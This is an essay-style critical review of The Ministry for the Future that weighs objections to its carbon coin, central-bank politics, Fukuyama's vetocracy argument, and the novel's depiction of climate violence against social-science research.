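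Inspectors would also have to keep checking long after the coin was spent. The *Current Affairs* essay "The Ministry for the Future, or Do Authors Dream of Electric Jeeps?" cites eleven Chinese chemical companies that captured a powerful greenhouse gas while they were subsidised, then stopped when the subsidy ended, although they could have continued cheaply. The coin raises a similar problem because it pays the owner of an oil field now for leaving the oil in the ground for a century. If a Saudi government reopened the wells in year forty, someone would have to recover the money, and the novel's international bodies have no power to make a state do anything.

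Robinson accepts that there would be "strange corruption and problems", but says that anyone who pays for something has to check that it was done. This is fair, and governments routinely run imperfect subsidies. But the coin has less room for error than most subsidies, because investors are supposed to trust it as money. If many of the certificates turned out to be false, the central banks would still owe the full price.

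### Blockchain

Maria Farrell, who works on technology policy, objected to the blockchain that Robinson's characters use to secure the coin. A blockchain is a record shared among many computers so that no single one controls it. Bitcoin, the best-known example, relies on "proof of work", in which computers race to solve pointless calculations, and the electricity this uses makes cheating expensive. She wrote in 2021 that blockchains were using as much energy as Sweden. She argued that the carbon coin would at best use up renewable power that people needed for something else, and at worst add to the emissions it was meant to cut.

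Robinson conceded that the word was a mistake. Computing experts had told him that a blockchain doesn't need proof of work, and he said he shared her disgust at bitcoin. The concession barely affects the plot. Proof of work is useful when the people sharing a record don't trust anyone to keep it, but holders of the carbon coin already have to trust the central banks to buy it back, so the same banks could record who owns what in an ordinary database.

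### Inflation

The economists on *Pricing Nature* were more worried about what the new money would buy. Suzi Kerr, chief economist of the Environmental Defense Fund, pointed out that building a clean energy system takes people, minerals and equipment, which a central bank can't create. In a recession, new money can put idle workers and factories to use. At other times, the people who receive it have to outbid other buyers, which raises prices.

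Robinson's bankers sensibly agree to the coin during a depression, when the risk of inflation is lowest, but they keep paying it long afterwards. Kortum objected to this, saying that creating money makes sense in a slump or a lockdown but that a central bank should stop as the economy recovers. Bill English, a Yale professor who used to work at the Federal Reserve, expected the rewards to cost several trillion dollars a year and to cause a lot of inflation. He pointed out that the entire stock of US currency was only about $2 trillion, though this comparison makes the task look a little harder than it is, because most new money takes the form of entries in bank accounts rather than notes and coins.

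In the novel, Janus Athena says there would be "less worry about devaluing money" because banks issue coins only in step with the carbon that people store. This doesn't answer Kerr. A coin proves that a ton of carbon is out of the air, but the person who earned it will spend it on food or a tractor, and storing the carbon produced neither. Current Affairs similarly says that burning carbon provides food, heat and movement now, while not burning it may provide a habitable world later. The habitable world is worth paying for, but someone has to consume less in the meantime. With the coin, they may pay through higher prices for goods such as bread, which are harder to recognize as a charge than a tax.

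In *Money's Place*, Seijo (2023) reads the novel as centred on Modern Monetary Theory, which holds that a government that issues its own currency can't run out of it. Robinson was less sure of the label, and told Tucker that he had relied mainly on a left-wing version of Keynes. The label makes little difference here, because followers of Modern Monetary Theory also treat inflation as the limit on what a government can spend.

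It is uncertain how high inflation would go, though Chen's paper preliminarily assesses that it would be "moderate" if governments carried out the policy as designed. Europe's carbon price is a different policy, but evidence from it gives some reason for caution. In April 2026, Brookings' *Carbon pricing and inflation expectations* reported that unexpected tightening of carbon policy had led to sustained increases in investors' inflation expectations, and that investors did not seem to expect the European Central Bank to counteract the inflation. Robinson's characters want a rising carbon tax as well as the coin, so both policies would put pressure on prices at once.

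### Would central banks do it?

The law gives the Federal Reserve a mandate to pursue stable prices, maximum employment and moderate long-term interest rates, along with a responsibility for financial stability. English thought this allowed the Fed to make banks measure their climate risks, for instance before lending on houses in coastal Florida, but probably not to encourage lower emissions. One of the podcast's hosts reasonably asked how anyone could keep prices stable and people in work on a planet 3 or 4°C warmer. Mary makes much the same argument in the novel, but the Fed reads its mandate narrowly.

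Congress could change the mandate, but English pointed out that it could also pass climate taxes and subsidies itself, and that these would be more powerful. This is a serious problem for the coin in the United States, because its main political attraction was that it did not need a vote. In the novel, as Green notes, the Ministry's fallback plan is for friendly governments to threaten to take away the central banks' independence. Robinson has also cited the British Treasury's takeover of the Bank of England during the Second World War. In both examples, governments can make central banks pay for an emergency, but only if those governments already want to act.

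The European Central Bank has more room to act on climate. Its second task, once inflation is under control, is to support the European Union's general economic policies, which include cutting emissions. English cited a speech in which Isabel Schnabel, a member of the bank's governing council, made this argument. Even so, supporting the EU's policies is quite different from paying Saudi Arabia to leave oil in the ground.

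When the novel came out, central banks seemed to be moving in Robinson's direction. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial regulators that share research on climate risk, had more than 80 members by early 2021, including the Fed, which joined in December 2020. In his review, Robins wondered why Robinson's fictional bankers took so long when a real network was already running, though he added that it was still far from anything like a carbon coin. Robinson learned of the network only after finishing the book. The network had published nine ways for central banks to favour green finance, and Robinson asked whether the coin stood for all nine or would be a tenth. It would be a tenth, because the network's options adjust the terms on which central banks lend, accept collateral and buy securities, and none involves giving money away.

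The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said in January 2023 that the Fed was not and would not become a "climate policymaker", which is close to what Jane Yablonski tells Mary in the novel. On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Fed announced that it had left the network, saying the group's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. Naidu had asked what would stop central banks from going back on the coin later, and the Fed's departure suggests that he was right to worry. Membership committed the Fed to almost nothing and still lasted only about four years, while Robinson's bankers have to guarantee a return for a hundred years.

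Other central banks stayed in the network, and some have done more than research. Since late 2021 the People's Bank of China has lent at low interest rates to commercial banks that finance clean energy and other projects that cut carbon. The European Central Bank announced in July 2025 that, from the second half of 2026, it would assign a lower collateral value to some company bonds if the shift away from fossil fuels threatened their value. But Chinese banks have to repay what they borrow, and the European measure mainly protects the central bank from losses.

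Janus Athena tells Mary that any central bank could try the coin, though it would be best for the United States, China and the European Union to start together. Because the Fed is unwilling, the others would have to start without it. That is when Kerr's last objection is hardest to answer. She asked why politicians would let their central bank use its limited room for creating money to cut emissions in other countries. If China and Europe paid for the coins, their citizens would bear the risk of inflation, while Americans would get the same cooler climate without paying or taking that risk.

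## Francis Fukuyama's objection

Kerr's question of why politicians would let their central bank pay for cutting other countries' emissions is more political than financial. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford University, made a political objection to the novel as a whole in "We're Cooked", an essay that the online magazine American Purpose published on 2 August 2021. He is best known for arguing in 1989 that liberal democracy and capitalism had no serious rival left.

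Summaries of the novel's critical reception quote two phrases from Fukuyama's essay. He called the novel "ludicrously unrealistic" and wrote that "Robinson posits the most optimistic possible political developments at every turn". These phrases give his verdict but not his reasoning. *Still Room for Hope* (2023), a reply on a sociologist's blog, similarly paraphrases him as saying that the story is too optimistic because people always make the right political decisions in the end.

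Robinson could accept most of the longer phrase, since he set out to write a best case, but "at every turn" is an exaggeration. The central bankers turn Mary down for years, the Paris uprising fails, and the Ministry's lawyers achieve almost nothing. Carson notes that the Ministry meets little but "bureaucratic stonewalling" at first. A more optimistic author could have had governments act before 20 million people died. Fukuyama is still broadly right, because nearly everyone whose consent the plot needs eventually gives it.

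Whether they could plausibly consent is still disputed. Fukuyama's other writing on climate policy suggests why he might doubt it, but applying that writing to the novel is an inference.

### What he thinks stands in the way

In *How to Think about Climate Policy*, an early 2023 essay that does not mention the novel, Fukuyama writes that the COP process "has failed". He starts from the free-rider problem. A country that cuts its emissions pays heavily at once, while the benefits come later and go mostly to everyone else, so each government is tempted to wait for the others. Treaties were meant to get them to act together, but he says governments have regularly broken their pledges, and the latest ones fall due in 20 to 40 years, when no politician now in office will have to answer for them.

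Robinson's characters are just as scathing about climate treaties. In the excerpt that the Chicago Review of Books published as *A Time of Troubles* (2020), the Indian leader Chandra Mukajee accuses other governments, at an emergency meeting after the heat wave, of ignoring their promised cuts and not paying into the funds they had agreed to. She calls the whole agreement "a joke, a lie". In *What Was Climate Politics?*, Mackenzie and Sahay (2026) are nearly as gloomy about the real negotiations. They wrote after another inconclusive conference, in Turkey, that technology and state-led intervention were overtaking the talks. A low opinion of treaties is therefore no reason to reject the novel, in which the treaty body can't order anyone to do anything.

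Fukuyama thinks the real obstacles are inside each country. A government has to persuade voters to put emissions ahead of other things they want, and then carry out its decisions. He thinks governments have learned that punishing people for emissions generally doesn't work. He approves of the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, because it offers rewards without new taxes or penalties. Since cutting emissions benefits the public but costs whoever does it, he thinks the public should pay.

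The carbon coin follows the same principle. Fukuyama's argument does not require him to support central banks creating the money, but it does mean that he and Robinson agree on more than the phrase "ludicrously unrealistic" suggests.

His rule about penalties is too sweeping, because Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991. Rewards can also be politically fragile. In 2025 Congress cut back many of the subsidies in the law that Fukuyama had praised. He was himself too optimistic about American politics. In the same essay he described Donald Trump's wing of the Republican Party as "in decline" and hoped that it would not set the agenda, but Trump was president again two years later.

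### Vetocracy

Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a political system in which so many actors can block decisions that little gets done. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* (Rinehart, 2024) quotes his short definition, "rule by veto". The actors blocking a project may have different objections, and none of them has to oppose climate policy. One landowner may object to a pylon while an environmental group sues over a bird habitat and a state regulator asks why local customers should pay for a power line that serves another state.

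Electricity is one of Fukuyama's main examples. In Persuasion's *An Abundance Reading List*, he writes that Texas and Oklahoma lead the United States in alternative energy, helped by strong winds and lighter permitting rules. But the power has to reach places such as the West Coast, and a transmission line takes nearly ten years to complete. A lawsuit can end such a project even if it fails in court, because the developer has to keep paying staff and lenders throughout a long case.

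Fukuyama has repeatedly applied the idea of vetocracy to climate policy. *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation* (2022) blamed it for the failure of recent environmental legislation in the United States, probably referring to Senator Joe Manchin's proposal to speed up permits for energy projects, which had failed in the Senate four days earlier. *Where Political Science Can Help Us Deal with Climate Change* (January 2023) argued that his discipline had been slow to address climate change but could help with the obstacles to national action. In March 2023 he lectured on *Overcoming Vetocracy* at Indiana University.

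Fukuyama blames both the left and the right for the vetoes. In *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), an interview with Jacobin, he said that decades of suspicion of the state on both sides had helped produce America's current crisis. He also told GZERO Media (2025) that "you can't build anything in the United States right now", and that frustration with this gridlock draws some voters towards authoritarian leaders who promise to act.

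Fukuyama's remedies are mostly national. When the interviewer in Noema's *Francis Fukuyama* asked whether states should hand some authority to a supranational body that could deal with problems like climate change, he replied that he was probably a bigger fan of the nation-state. Robinson's Ministry would give him little reason to object on this point, since member states give up no power to it. Most of the power that matters in the plot belongs to central banks, which are national institutions except in the euro area.

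### Who could block the carbon coin

In the seminar that Farrell edited, Todd Tucker remarked that veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a decision, "melt away" in the novel. The bankers' agreement on the carbon coin in chapter 60 is a good test of his remark because so much of the later story depends on it.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve would probably need a new law before it could take part. Current law lets it buy only certain assets, mostly government-backed debt, and carbon certificates are not among them. A creative lawyer might argue that the coin is a foreign currency, which the Fed may buy, but judges would then decide whether it qualifies. The table applies Fukuyama's idea to the coin, but the count is not his.

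| Place | Who could block the coin | How |
|---|---|---|
| United States | House of Representatives | Vote down the law or never bring it to a vote |
| United States | Senate | Keep debate open, for which 41 of the 100 senators are usually enough |
| United States | President | Veto the law, or appoint opponents to the Fed's board as seats fall vacant |
| United States | The Fed's policy committee | Decline to use the new power |
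| United States | Federal courts | Rule that the Fed or Congress has exceeded its authority |
| Euro area | Governing Council of the European Central Bank | Vote against joining |
| Euro area | European and national courts | Rule that the payments break the EU treaties |
| China | Communist Party leadership | Tell the central bank not to join |

That makes eight that would have to agree, not counting Britain, Japan or anyone else. If each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all eight would agree about 17 percent of the time. EU treaties also forbid the European Central Bank to finance member governments directly, so paying Germany to leave its coal underground would invite a lawsuit in the European courts. If the bank lost, changing the treaties would require the consent of all 27 members.

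China has only one entry, and in the novel the Chinese central banker is the first to agree. This fits the vetocracy argument, though Robinson may have had other reasons for it. The same argument makes India's geoengineering one of the more believable steps in the book, because a determined cabinet with an air force could order the flights without asking a foreign parliament. The novel's Indian farm reforms are harder to believe. In 2020 the real Indian government, which had a large majority, passed three laws to change how farmers sell their crops, but it repealed them the following year after mass protests, even though none of the protesters held a formal veto.

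The figure of 17 percent assumes that the eight veto holders decide independently, but in an emergency they don't. In March 2020 the Senate passed a $2.2 trillion pandemic relief bill by 96 votes to none. The Fed also used emergency powers to support the market for company bonds, which it can't normally buy. This required the Treasury's approval but no new vote in Congress. A shock can therefore persuade many veto holders at once, which is roughly the effect that the flood, the depression and the strikes have in Robinson's novel.

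But the Fed's emergency powers allow it to make loans secured against losses, whereas the carbon coin is in effect a grant. Pandemic relief also went largely to Americans, who saw the money arrive within weeks, while much of the coin money would go to foreign owners of oil and coal. Even if an emergency made Congress willing to spend trillions, it might not be willing to spend them this way. So Tucker's remark holds for the coin. Robinson shows the bankers changing their minds but says much less about why legislators and judges would let them act.

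### When vetoes help

The political scientist George Tsebelis refined the idea that more vetoes mean less action. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that change gets harder as more people must agree and as their preferences move further apart. A president and two houses of Congress controlled by one disciplined party may behave almost like a single actor. On this view, the number of entries in the table, eight, matters less than how far apart their preferences are, and a disaster helps only if it brings those preferences closer together.

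Some countries impose costly climate policies even though many parties have a say. *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-Term Policymaking* (Jared Finnegan, 2022) compares rich democracies and finds that those with proportional elections and regular bargaining between government and organised interests were more willing to accept costs now for benefits later. Proportional elections usually produce coalitions, and each partner can bring the government down. But a party that loses a few percent of the vote under such rules rarely loses power altogether, so it can risk an unpopular tax. Regular bargaining also gives companies a chance to win compensation before they decide whether to oppose a policy. Sweden has both institutions and a long-standing carbon tax.

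This evidence weakens the case for treating every veto as an obstacle. It also suggests that the United States, Fukuyama's main example, is a poor guide to what other democracies can do. However, Robinson's plot depends on American cooperation, so Sweden's example doesn't answer Fukuyama's objection.

Even in the United States, it is uncertain how much speeding up permits would help. *American Affairs* supports Fukuyama, arguing that opponents can stall or cancel every form of energy generation and that even approval often doesn't settle the matter. The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* asks whether permitting reform is the key to the energy transition. The reformers' main target is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. A private solar farm on private land may not fall under that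 law at all, and it still needs investors, customers and a connection to the grid. Faster permits can also speed up gas pipelines.

Vetoes can also protect a climate policy once it exists. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. The carbon coin is guaranteed for a hundred years, so it would have to survive many changes of government. If starting the coin required eight separate approvals, ending it might require several too. A scheme that central bankers could adopt in a single meeting, as they do in the novel, would be much easier to abandon.

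Courts can also use their veto to demand more action. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030 and so threatened the freedom of younger people. The government then moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In the novel, Tatiana, the Ministry's lawyer, is close to despair about the courts, so Robinson may have been too pessimistic about this one institution.

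### The replies to Fukuyama

*Still Room for Hope* answers Fukuyama most directly. It argues that he misunderstands the purpose of the book, which it calls a "fictionalised manifesto". On this reading, Robinson describes the best possible outcome to show that a better future is within people's power. This is a good reply if Fukuyama only meant that the events are improbable, since a best case may well be improbable.

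Defending the book as a manifesto is a poor reply if Fukuyama meant that real institutions could not behave as they do in the novel, because it explains why Robinson wrote the book and not whether its politics could work. Saying that something is within our power is a claim about what governments and voters can do, and calling the book a manifesto does not support that claim. If anything, it raises the standard. The reviewer on the blog Asking the Wrong Questions reads the novel as a "polemic and proposed roadmap", and someone who intends to follow a roadmap needs to know whether its steps are possible.

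Blissex, a commenter on the blog post, makes a sharper criticism than the phrases quoted from Fukuyama. Blissex says the novel has no theory of social change, only a sequence of events that happen "because various people decide they should happen". This is too harsh, because Robinson gives his characters plenty of reasons to act, including a flood, a depression and the fear of being murdered. But it suggests a fair way to test each step, by asking whether the people who could block it have a reason not to.

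Defenders of the novel can best meet that test by pointing to its disasters. Briggle (2022), in *Climate of Violence*, observes that serious action in the story comes only after things turn deadly. Robinson asks what governments might do after losses that no living politician has faced, not whether they would agree to the carbon coin under today's pressures. The American response to the pandemic shows that veto points can be overcome quickly in such conditions. Fukuyama himself seems open to a version of this argument. Bauer (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, describes a discussion of whether reform would take a crisis, in which Fukuyama suggested that the years after Trump might bring permitting and civil service reforms that were previously out of reach.

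The disasters answer part of the charge. They explain why people act, but they don't explain as well what people choose to do. After a flood in Los Angeles, Congress would most easily agree on money for Los Angeles. It could rebuild the city and raise the flood walls without paying anyone in Saudi Arabia to leave oil in the ground. The link is stronger in India, because the government of the country hit by the heat wave also controls the aircraft and the coal plants. The disasters therefore explain the Indian part of the story well, and the bankers' part less well.

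Another defence concerns who does the work. The Lowy Institute's *Book review* suggests that "putting the fate of the world in the hands of boring bureaucrats" may not sound compelling but might be right. The suggestion has some merit, because officials who stay in their posts for decades can pursue a policy for longer than most elected politicians, and central bankers moved faster than most parliaments in 2008 and 2020. Fukuyama does not seem to oppose such officials either. In *Why American Governments Can’t Get Things Done*, he complains about the red tape and veto points that limit what they can do.

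The Lowy reviewer's point does not answer the objection that Fukuyama's work on vetocracy implies. Robinson's officials are believable as people. Mary is patient, the bankers are cautious, and their meetings are realistically dull. But a competent Fed official would also know that the law doesn't allow the Fed to buy carbon certificates, and would say so.

Naidu criticised the novel's reliance on central banks but supported its piecemeal route to change. That route may be a better defence of the novel than any of the direct replies. Fewer people can usually block small measures, and some create new supporters. A state that subsidises wind farms soon has landowners who collect rent from them and towns that depend on the taxes, as parts of Texas do now. Much of the novel follows this route, through local farms, cooperatives and restoration projects that can begin without worldwide agreement.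 But the fastest emissions cuts depend on the carbon coin, which needs the consent of more governments than almost anything else in the book.

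## Objections about vested interests, great powers and violence

Fukuyama's idea of vetocracy is mainly about how many people can block a decision. In *Can the World's Bankers Really Save the Climate?*, Green (2021), a political scientist at the University of Toronto, focused more on what those people own. She wrote about "climate-forcing asset holders", such as fossil fuel and mining companies, electric utilities and heavy manufacturers. They fight serious climate policy as a threat to their existence because it could make much of their property worthless. When she wrote, net-zero pledges covered 61 percent of global emissions, but only a fifth of the pledges met basic standards such as interim targets and a published plan.

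Green praised Robinson for seeing that cutting emissions takes both money and state power. But she thought the novel "wishes away the obstructionism of the powerful" by inventing a new banking system. She also wrote that the book contains "no mass mobilization" apart from the Children of Kali.

### Robinson's thirteen chapters

Robinson answered the charge about mobilisation with his list of thirteen chapters. Readers can easily check the list against the chapter-by-chapter summaries in SuperSummary's study guide and the wiki Reboil.

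| Chapter | What happens | What the people involved want | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Refugees riot at a Swiss processing centre | Not to go back | The Swiss let them travel on to France |
| 39 | A secret group takes the Davos meeting hostage | To shame the rich | The hostages go home, mostly unmoved |
| 41 | A city of a million people runs out of water | To get through the drought | People cooperate until it rains |
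| 55 | Protesters occupy Paris | A greener society without capitalism | The police clear the streets |
| 60 | Strikes and protests spread around the world | A different economy | They add to the pressure on the central bankers |
| 65 | Miners strike in Namibia | Decent food and treatment | African Union forces free them and give them the mine |
| 69 | Officers overthrow the Saudi royal family | A new regime | The new rulers leave their oil in the ground |
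| 73 (actually 72) | Conservationists and a herd of animals face down a militia | A wildlife corridor | They win the publicity battle |
| 75 | American students refuse to pay their debts, and millions protest in Beijing | Debt relief, and freedom to move within China | The state takes control of American banks, and China's ruling party reorganises |
| 82 | A narrator calls for a "Plan B" | Public ownership of necessities | None yet |
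| 85 | Environmental groups introduce themselves | To restore land and wildlife | None in the chapter |
| 101 | Hong Kong protests on and off for thirty years | Rights for the city | The city secures them |
| 103 | About three billion people join a ritual for the Earth | A sense of kinship | The narrator can't tell |

The list shows that Green was wrong to say there is no mass mobilisation. The line she quotes, "Demonstrations are parties", is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an argument between two voices in chapter 38. Katsiaficas quotes more of the passage in *The Impossible Dream*, and the speaker immediately asks about "coordinated mass action", such as a refusal to pay debts that crashes the banks. American students do this in chapter 75.

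But Robinson's list is padded with events that are not mass movements, namely a military coup, a hostage-taking by a small secret group and a city sharing out its water. The Namibian miners strike because they are starving. Only chapters 55 and 60 show large crowds demanding something like a green economy, and the police disperse the crowd in chapter 55. No event on the list shows voters defeating a coal company or the politicians it supports, so Green's complaint about the owners still stands.

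### Buying out the owners

In the novel, the owners of fossil fuels are mostly bought off. Saudi Arabia receives payments, oil companies become interested in pumping water in Antarctica, and by chapter 81 billionaires are settling for fifty million each. In the seminar, Naidu noted that Robinson had chosen to pay the carbon interests instead of defeating them. He raised the opposite argument, that they can't be bought off and a broad coalition has to defeat them, and asked what Robinson thought, but Robinson didn't address it.

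Some evidence supports Robinson. Germany's coal law of 2020 promised two lignite companies €4.35 billion in compensation and set 2038 as the latest date for closing the last plants. The government also promised coal regions up to €40 billion. This was one fuel in one rich country, but it shows that owners who see climate policy as a threat to their existence will sometimes accept compensation.

It may be harder to win over the people who live near the mines. Under Green's post, a commenter named Matt argued that much of the effective opposition to cutting emissions had come from ordinary people, such as unionised miners in Poland. He thought big industrial firms such as Siemens would do fine because they would sell the replacement technology. He also mentioned the anger in eastern Germany that was helping the far-right AfD. In the federal election of February 2025, the AfD came first in both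 Saxony and Brandenburg, the states that share the eastern coalfield. Voters there had many other reasons, including immigration, but the money for coal regions clearly had not ended the political discontent.

### The authoritarian right

Maria Farrell, who had criticised the novel's use of blockchain, also thought it said too little about the authoritarian right. She believed "hard-right, populist authoritarianism" was deliberately wrecking countries' ability to cooperate on the climate. She blamed much of this on social media companies, whose business model she thought stopped people from understanding the crisis and forming coalitions to deal with it. She wanted governments to break the companies up, whereas in the novel one brilliant technician and his team simply launch a better network.

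In his reply, Robinson discussed blockchain and Silicon Valley, where he said people reminded him of university professors. He thought it a bit harsh to call the computer world a haven for right-wing libertarians. He did not mention authoritarian governments, so he left her main political point unanswered.

The novel has right-wing nationalists, but they lose in the events that drive the plot, as they do in India and Brazil. Racists attack a food kitchen in Zurich, but the main consequence is that the police find Frank there and arrest him.

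This is one of the luckiest parts of the story, because Robinson includes nearly everything that might help the far right, including a terror campaign, 140 million refugees and a banking collapse. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. They found that the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average after a financial crisis, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 13. They found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions. There are exceptions, such as the United States, where voters chose Franklin Roosevelt in 1932. A best case can include that kind of luck, but Robinson hardly acknowledges that his story needs it.

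### Rival empires

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, doubted that central bankers would be free to save the world even if they wanted to. In 2019 he and Abraham Newman had described "weaponized interdependence". The world's payments and data pass through a few central points, and a state with legal power over one can monitor the traffic or shut other countries out. The United States can do this to foreign banks because those banks need American banks to settle most dollar payments.

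Farrell thought the novel described a world that was already disappearing. Robinson's bankers are pragmatists who gradually escape American power and work for everybody, but Farrell saw states taking back control of finance to use it against one another. In such a world, he argued, most climate action would have to come from the United States, China or the European Union acting in its own interest, and cooperation would depend on rivals agreeing to set their differences aside.

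Events the following year supported his argument. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. After that, any central bank would think hard before holding much of its wealth in a currency run jointly with its rivals. The carbon coin would be especially easy to freeze, because its administrators would know who held every coin. Saudi Arabia's new rulers would give up oil they control in return for money that others could freeze. Current Affairs raises the related question of whether the United States would let another country become one of the world's richest overnight for leaving its oil in the ground.

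Farrell thought that empires could be of some use. He pointed out that in 2008 the Federal Reserve lent enormous sums to foreign central banks because it feared a global crash. This makes Jane Yablonski, the Fed chair who tells Mary that her job is only to protect the dollar, seem more rigid than the real Fed. He also suggested that powerful states could impose climate rules on others, much as the Biden administration was then pressing for a global minimum tax on companies, and he mentioned European plans for a carbon tax at the border. Trump disowned the tax agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the EU's border charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods took effect in January 2026.

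Robinson admitted he found Farrell's argument confusing and translated it into his own terms. He sees history as a struggle between science and capitalism, in which the state and finance work together but also "arm-wrestle" for control. He hopes the state will win and use finance for the public. If Farrell meant that American power made a good future impossible, Robinson added, he disagreed.

Farrell was asking what happens when several states each control part of the financial system and use it against one another, not claiming that a good future is impossible, so this doesn't answer him. The problem he raised would get worse if every state prevailed over its own bankers.

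The novel answers the objection somewhat better than Robinson's reply does. In chapter 81, Russia comes to support the new economy because a warmer Siberia has not brought the gains it hoped for, and because it sees a chance to gain influence at America's expense. Farrell expected this kind of self-interest. In chapter 69, a new type of missile spreads around the world and makes conventional war pointless, because nobody can defend against it. That may keep the great powers from fighting, but it would not stop a government from freezing a rival's money.

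### A surface novel and a hidden one

The same missiles reach people who use them against pipelines and polluters. Belle Waring, who writes for Crooked Timber, argued in the Farrell seminar that this private violence forms a second book hidden beneath the main one. While Mary and her officials do the slow, boring work of saving the world, killers in the hidden book murder billionaires in their beds and bring down airliners. These attacks remove two of the biggest obstacles to cutting emissions, flying and beef.

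Waring wanted the surface novel to be the real one but suspected it wasn't. None of the main characters seems very upset by the Children of Kali. Mary asks Badim whether his people were behind Crash Day, and he denies it, but she keeps trusting him without knowing what he does. Waring thought this compromised Mary too. Nobody would call Gandhi non-violent, she wrote, if he had "also delegated some people to commit acts of violence". She was also uneasy that white characters get the airships and the wildlife while Indians do the killing. She imagined herself and her children on one of the planes as it fell, a scene Robinson admitted should have been in the book.

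Maria Farrell objected to how Mary is converted. She saw a successful woman politician learning her lesson at gunpoint as the revenge fantasy of every man who has threatened one. She also found the conversion implausible, because a former Irish foreign minister would have spent much of her time dealing with current and former terrorists in the Northern Ireland peace process. She would not need Frank to teach her that some people think the end justifies the means.

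Robinson agreed with Waring about the structure, but said he "didn't feel comfortable" judging how much violence was acceptable. He compared the two novels to American life, in which people live under the rule of law at home while their government's drones kill people abroad without trial. The comparison gives readers good reason to feel uncomfortable, but it doesn't show whether the violence in the story would work.

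Robinson has since become more willing to judge. In *To Capture the Present Moment, You Either Write Historical Fiction or Science Fiction* (Lykkeberg, 2025), an interview for the art journal e-flux, he distinguished sabotage from murder. He credited the distinction to Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, which came out after his novel. He said that destroying machinery that is ruining the biosphere is a moral good and perhaps a duty, while murder is "always bad, counterproductive, wrong to begin with". He said he would have added a couple of chapters to make this clear if he had read Malm in time. He also confirmed that the visitor who tells the Children of Kali to stop is Badim. According to SuperSummary, Badim tells them in that scene that he founded the group.

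If murder is counterproductive, Crash Day should have set the climate cause back, yet in the novel emissions fall at once. Robinson can fairly say that a novel has many voices and that he does not endorse them all. But the fall in emissions is an event in the story rather than a character's opinion, and he no longer seems to believe that killing people would have that effect.

### Reviewers on the left

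Some left-wing reviewers wanted the rebels to go further. Katsiaficas, a scholar of popular uprisings writing for the Institute for Anarchist Studies, asked whether the story would have been better if none of the 2,500 hostages at Davos had survived. Waring wanted them dead too, though she stressed that she meant only in fiction. Katsiaficas takes the chapter's sneering narrator, who boasts that the kidnapping achieved nothing, as evidence that Robinson despises radicals. This seems to be a misreading, because the narrator is one of the rich hostages and Robinson makes him unpleasant.

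Katsiaficas is more persuasive about Paris, where the occupation collapses after a single police charge. He contrasts it with Gwangju, South Korea, where citizens drove out paratroopers in 1980 and governed their city for nearly a week. The army then retook the city and killed many of them, but the uprising later inspired the movement that brought democracy in 1987. Robinson's Parisians also lose. More people seem aware of their issues afterwards, but Robinson does not follow them long enough to show whether their defeat led to anything. Katsiaficas also complains that Robinson treats legislation as the real remedy, when laws are largely a response to street movements. Carson, another anarchist, finds more popular organisation in the book, including debtors' groups that strike against the financial system.

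Current Affairs argued that the people who profit from the present system would "gleefully turn to torture, murder, and extrajudicial terror" to protect it, and that Robinson doesn't take the real barriers to eco-vigilantism seriously. Even Tatiana's killers are Russian gangsters, not state security forces. The magazine's language is lurid, but the danger is real, as the campaign group Global Witness counted 196 people killed in 2023 for defending land or the environment. The New Atlantis, which is not a left-wing magazine, simply lists eco-terrorism alongside "oddly effective diplomacy" and institutional reform as the things that save the world in the novel.

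### What research says about violence

In the seminar, Robinson said he had learned much about strikes from Erica Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, so the violence in his novel is a little surprising. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or create a new state. In their 2008 article on the data, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 percent of the violent ones. Their main explanation is that far more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, including people with friends in the police and army.

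These figures don't apply neatly to climate policy, because a carbon price is a very different goal from the fall of a dictator. Groups also choose violence partly because their situation is already hopeless, which makes violence look less effective than it is. Nonviolent campaigns have also been working less well lately. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of them had succeeded since 2010, though only 8 percent of violent ones had.

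Robinson's plot, however, combines violent and peaceful pressure. Sociologists call the violent or extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank might help the moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole movement look dangerous. The sociologist Herbert Haines found evidence that it helped moderates in the American civil rights movement, where outside funding for moderate groups increased as more radical ones became prominent in the 1960s.

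In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two online experiments that also support it. The 2,772 participants read about moderate and radical factions in the animal rights or climate movement. When the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants supported the moderates more, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. But the groups were imaginary, and nobody the participants knew was in danger.

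A study of real protests found a similar but small effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to support Friends of the Earth. The protests were nonviolent, but a judge later sentenced Roger Hallam, who helped plan them, to five years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to four. Public support for moderates may grow while the state punishes radicals, and Robinson's characters face surprisingly little such punishment.

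The results look worse when the radicals take up arms. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found no sign that having an armed group fighting at the same time made them more successful. Fewer people joined a peaceful campaign when an armed group was also fighting, which lowered the campaign's chances. Max Abrahms looked at 28 groups the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved only 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. The groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst.

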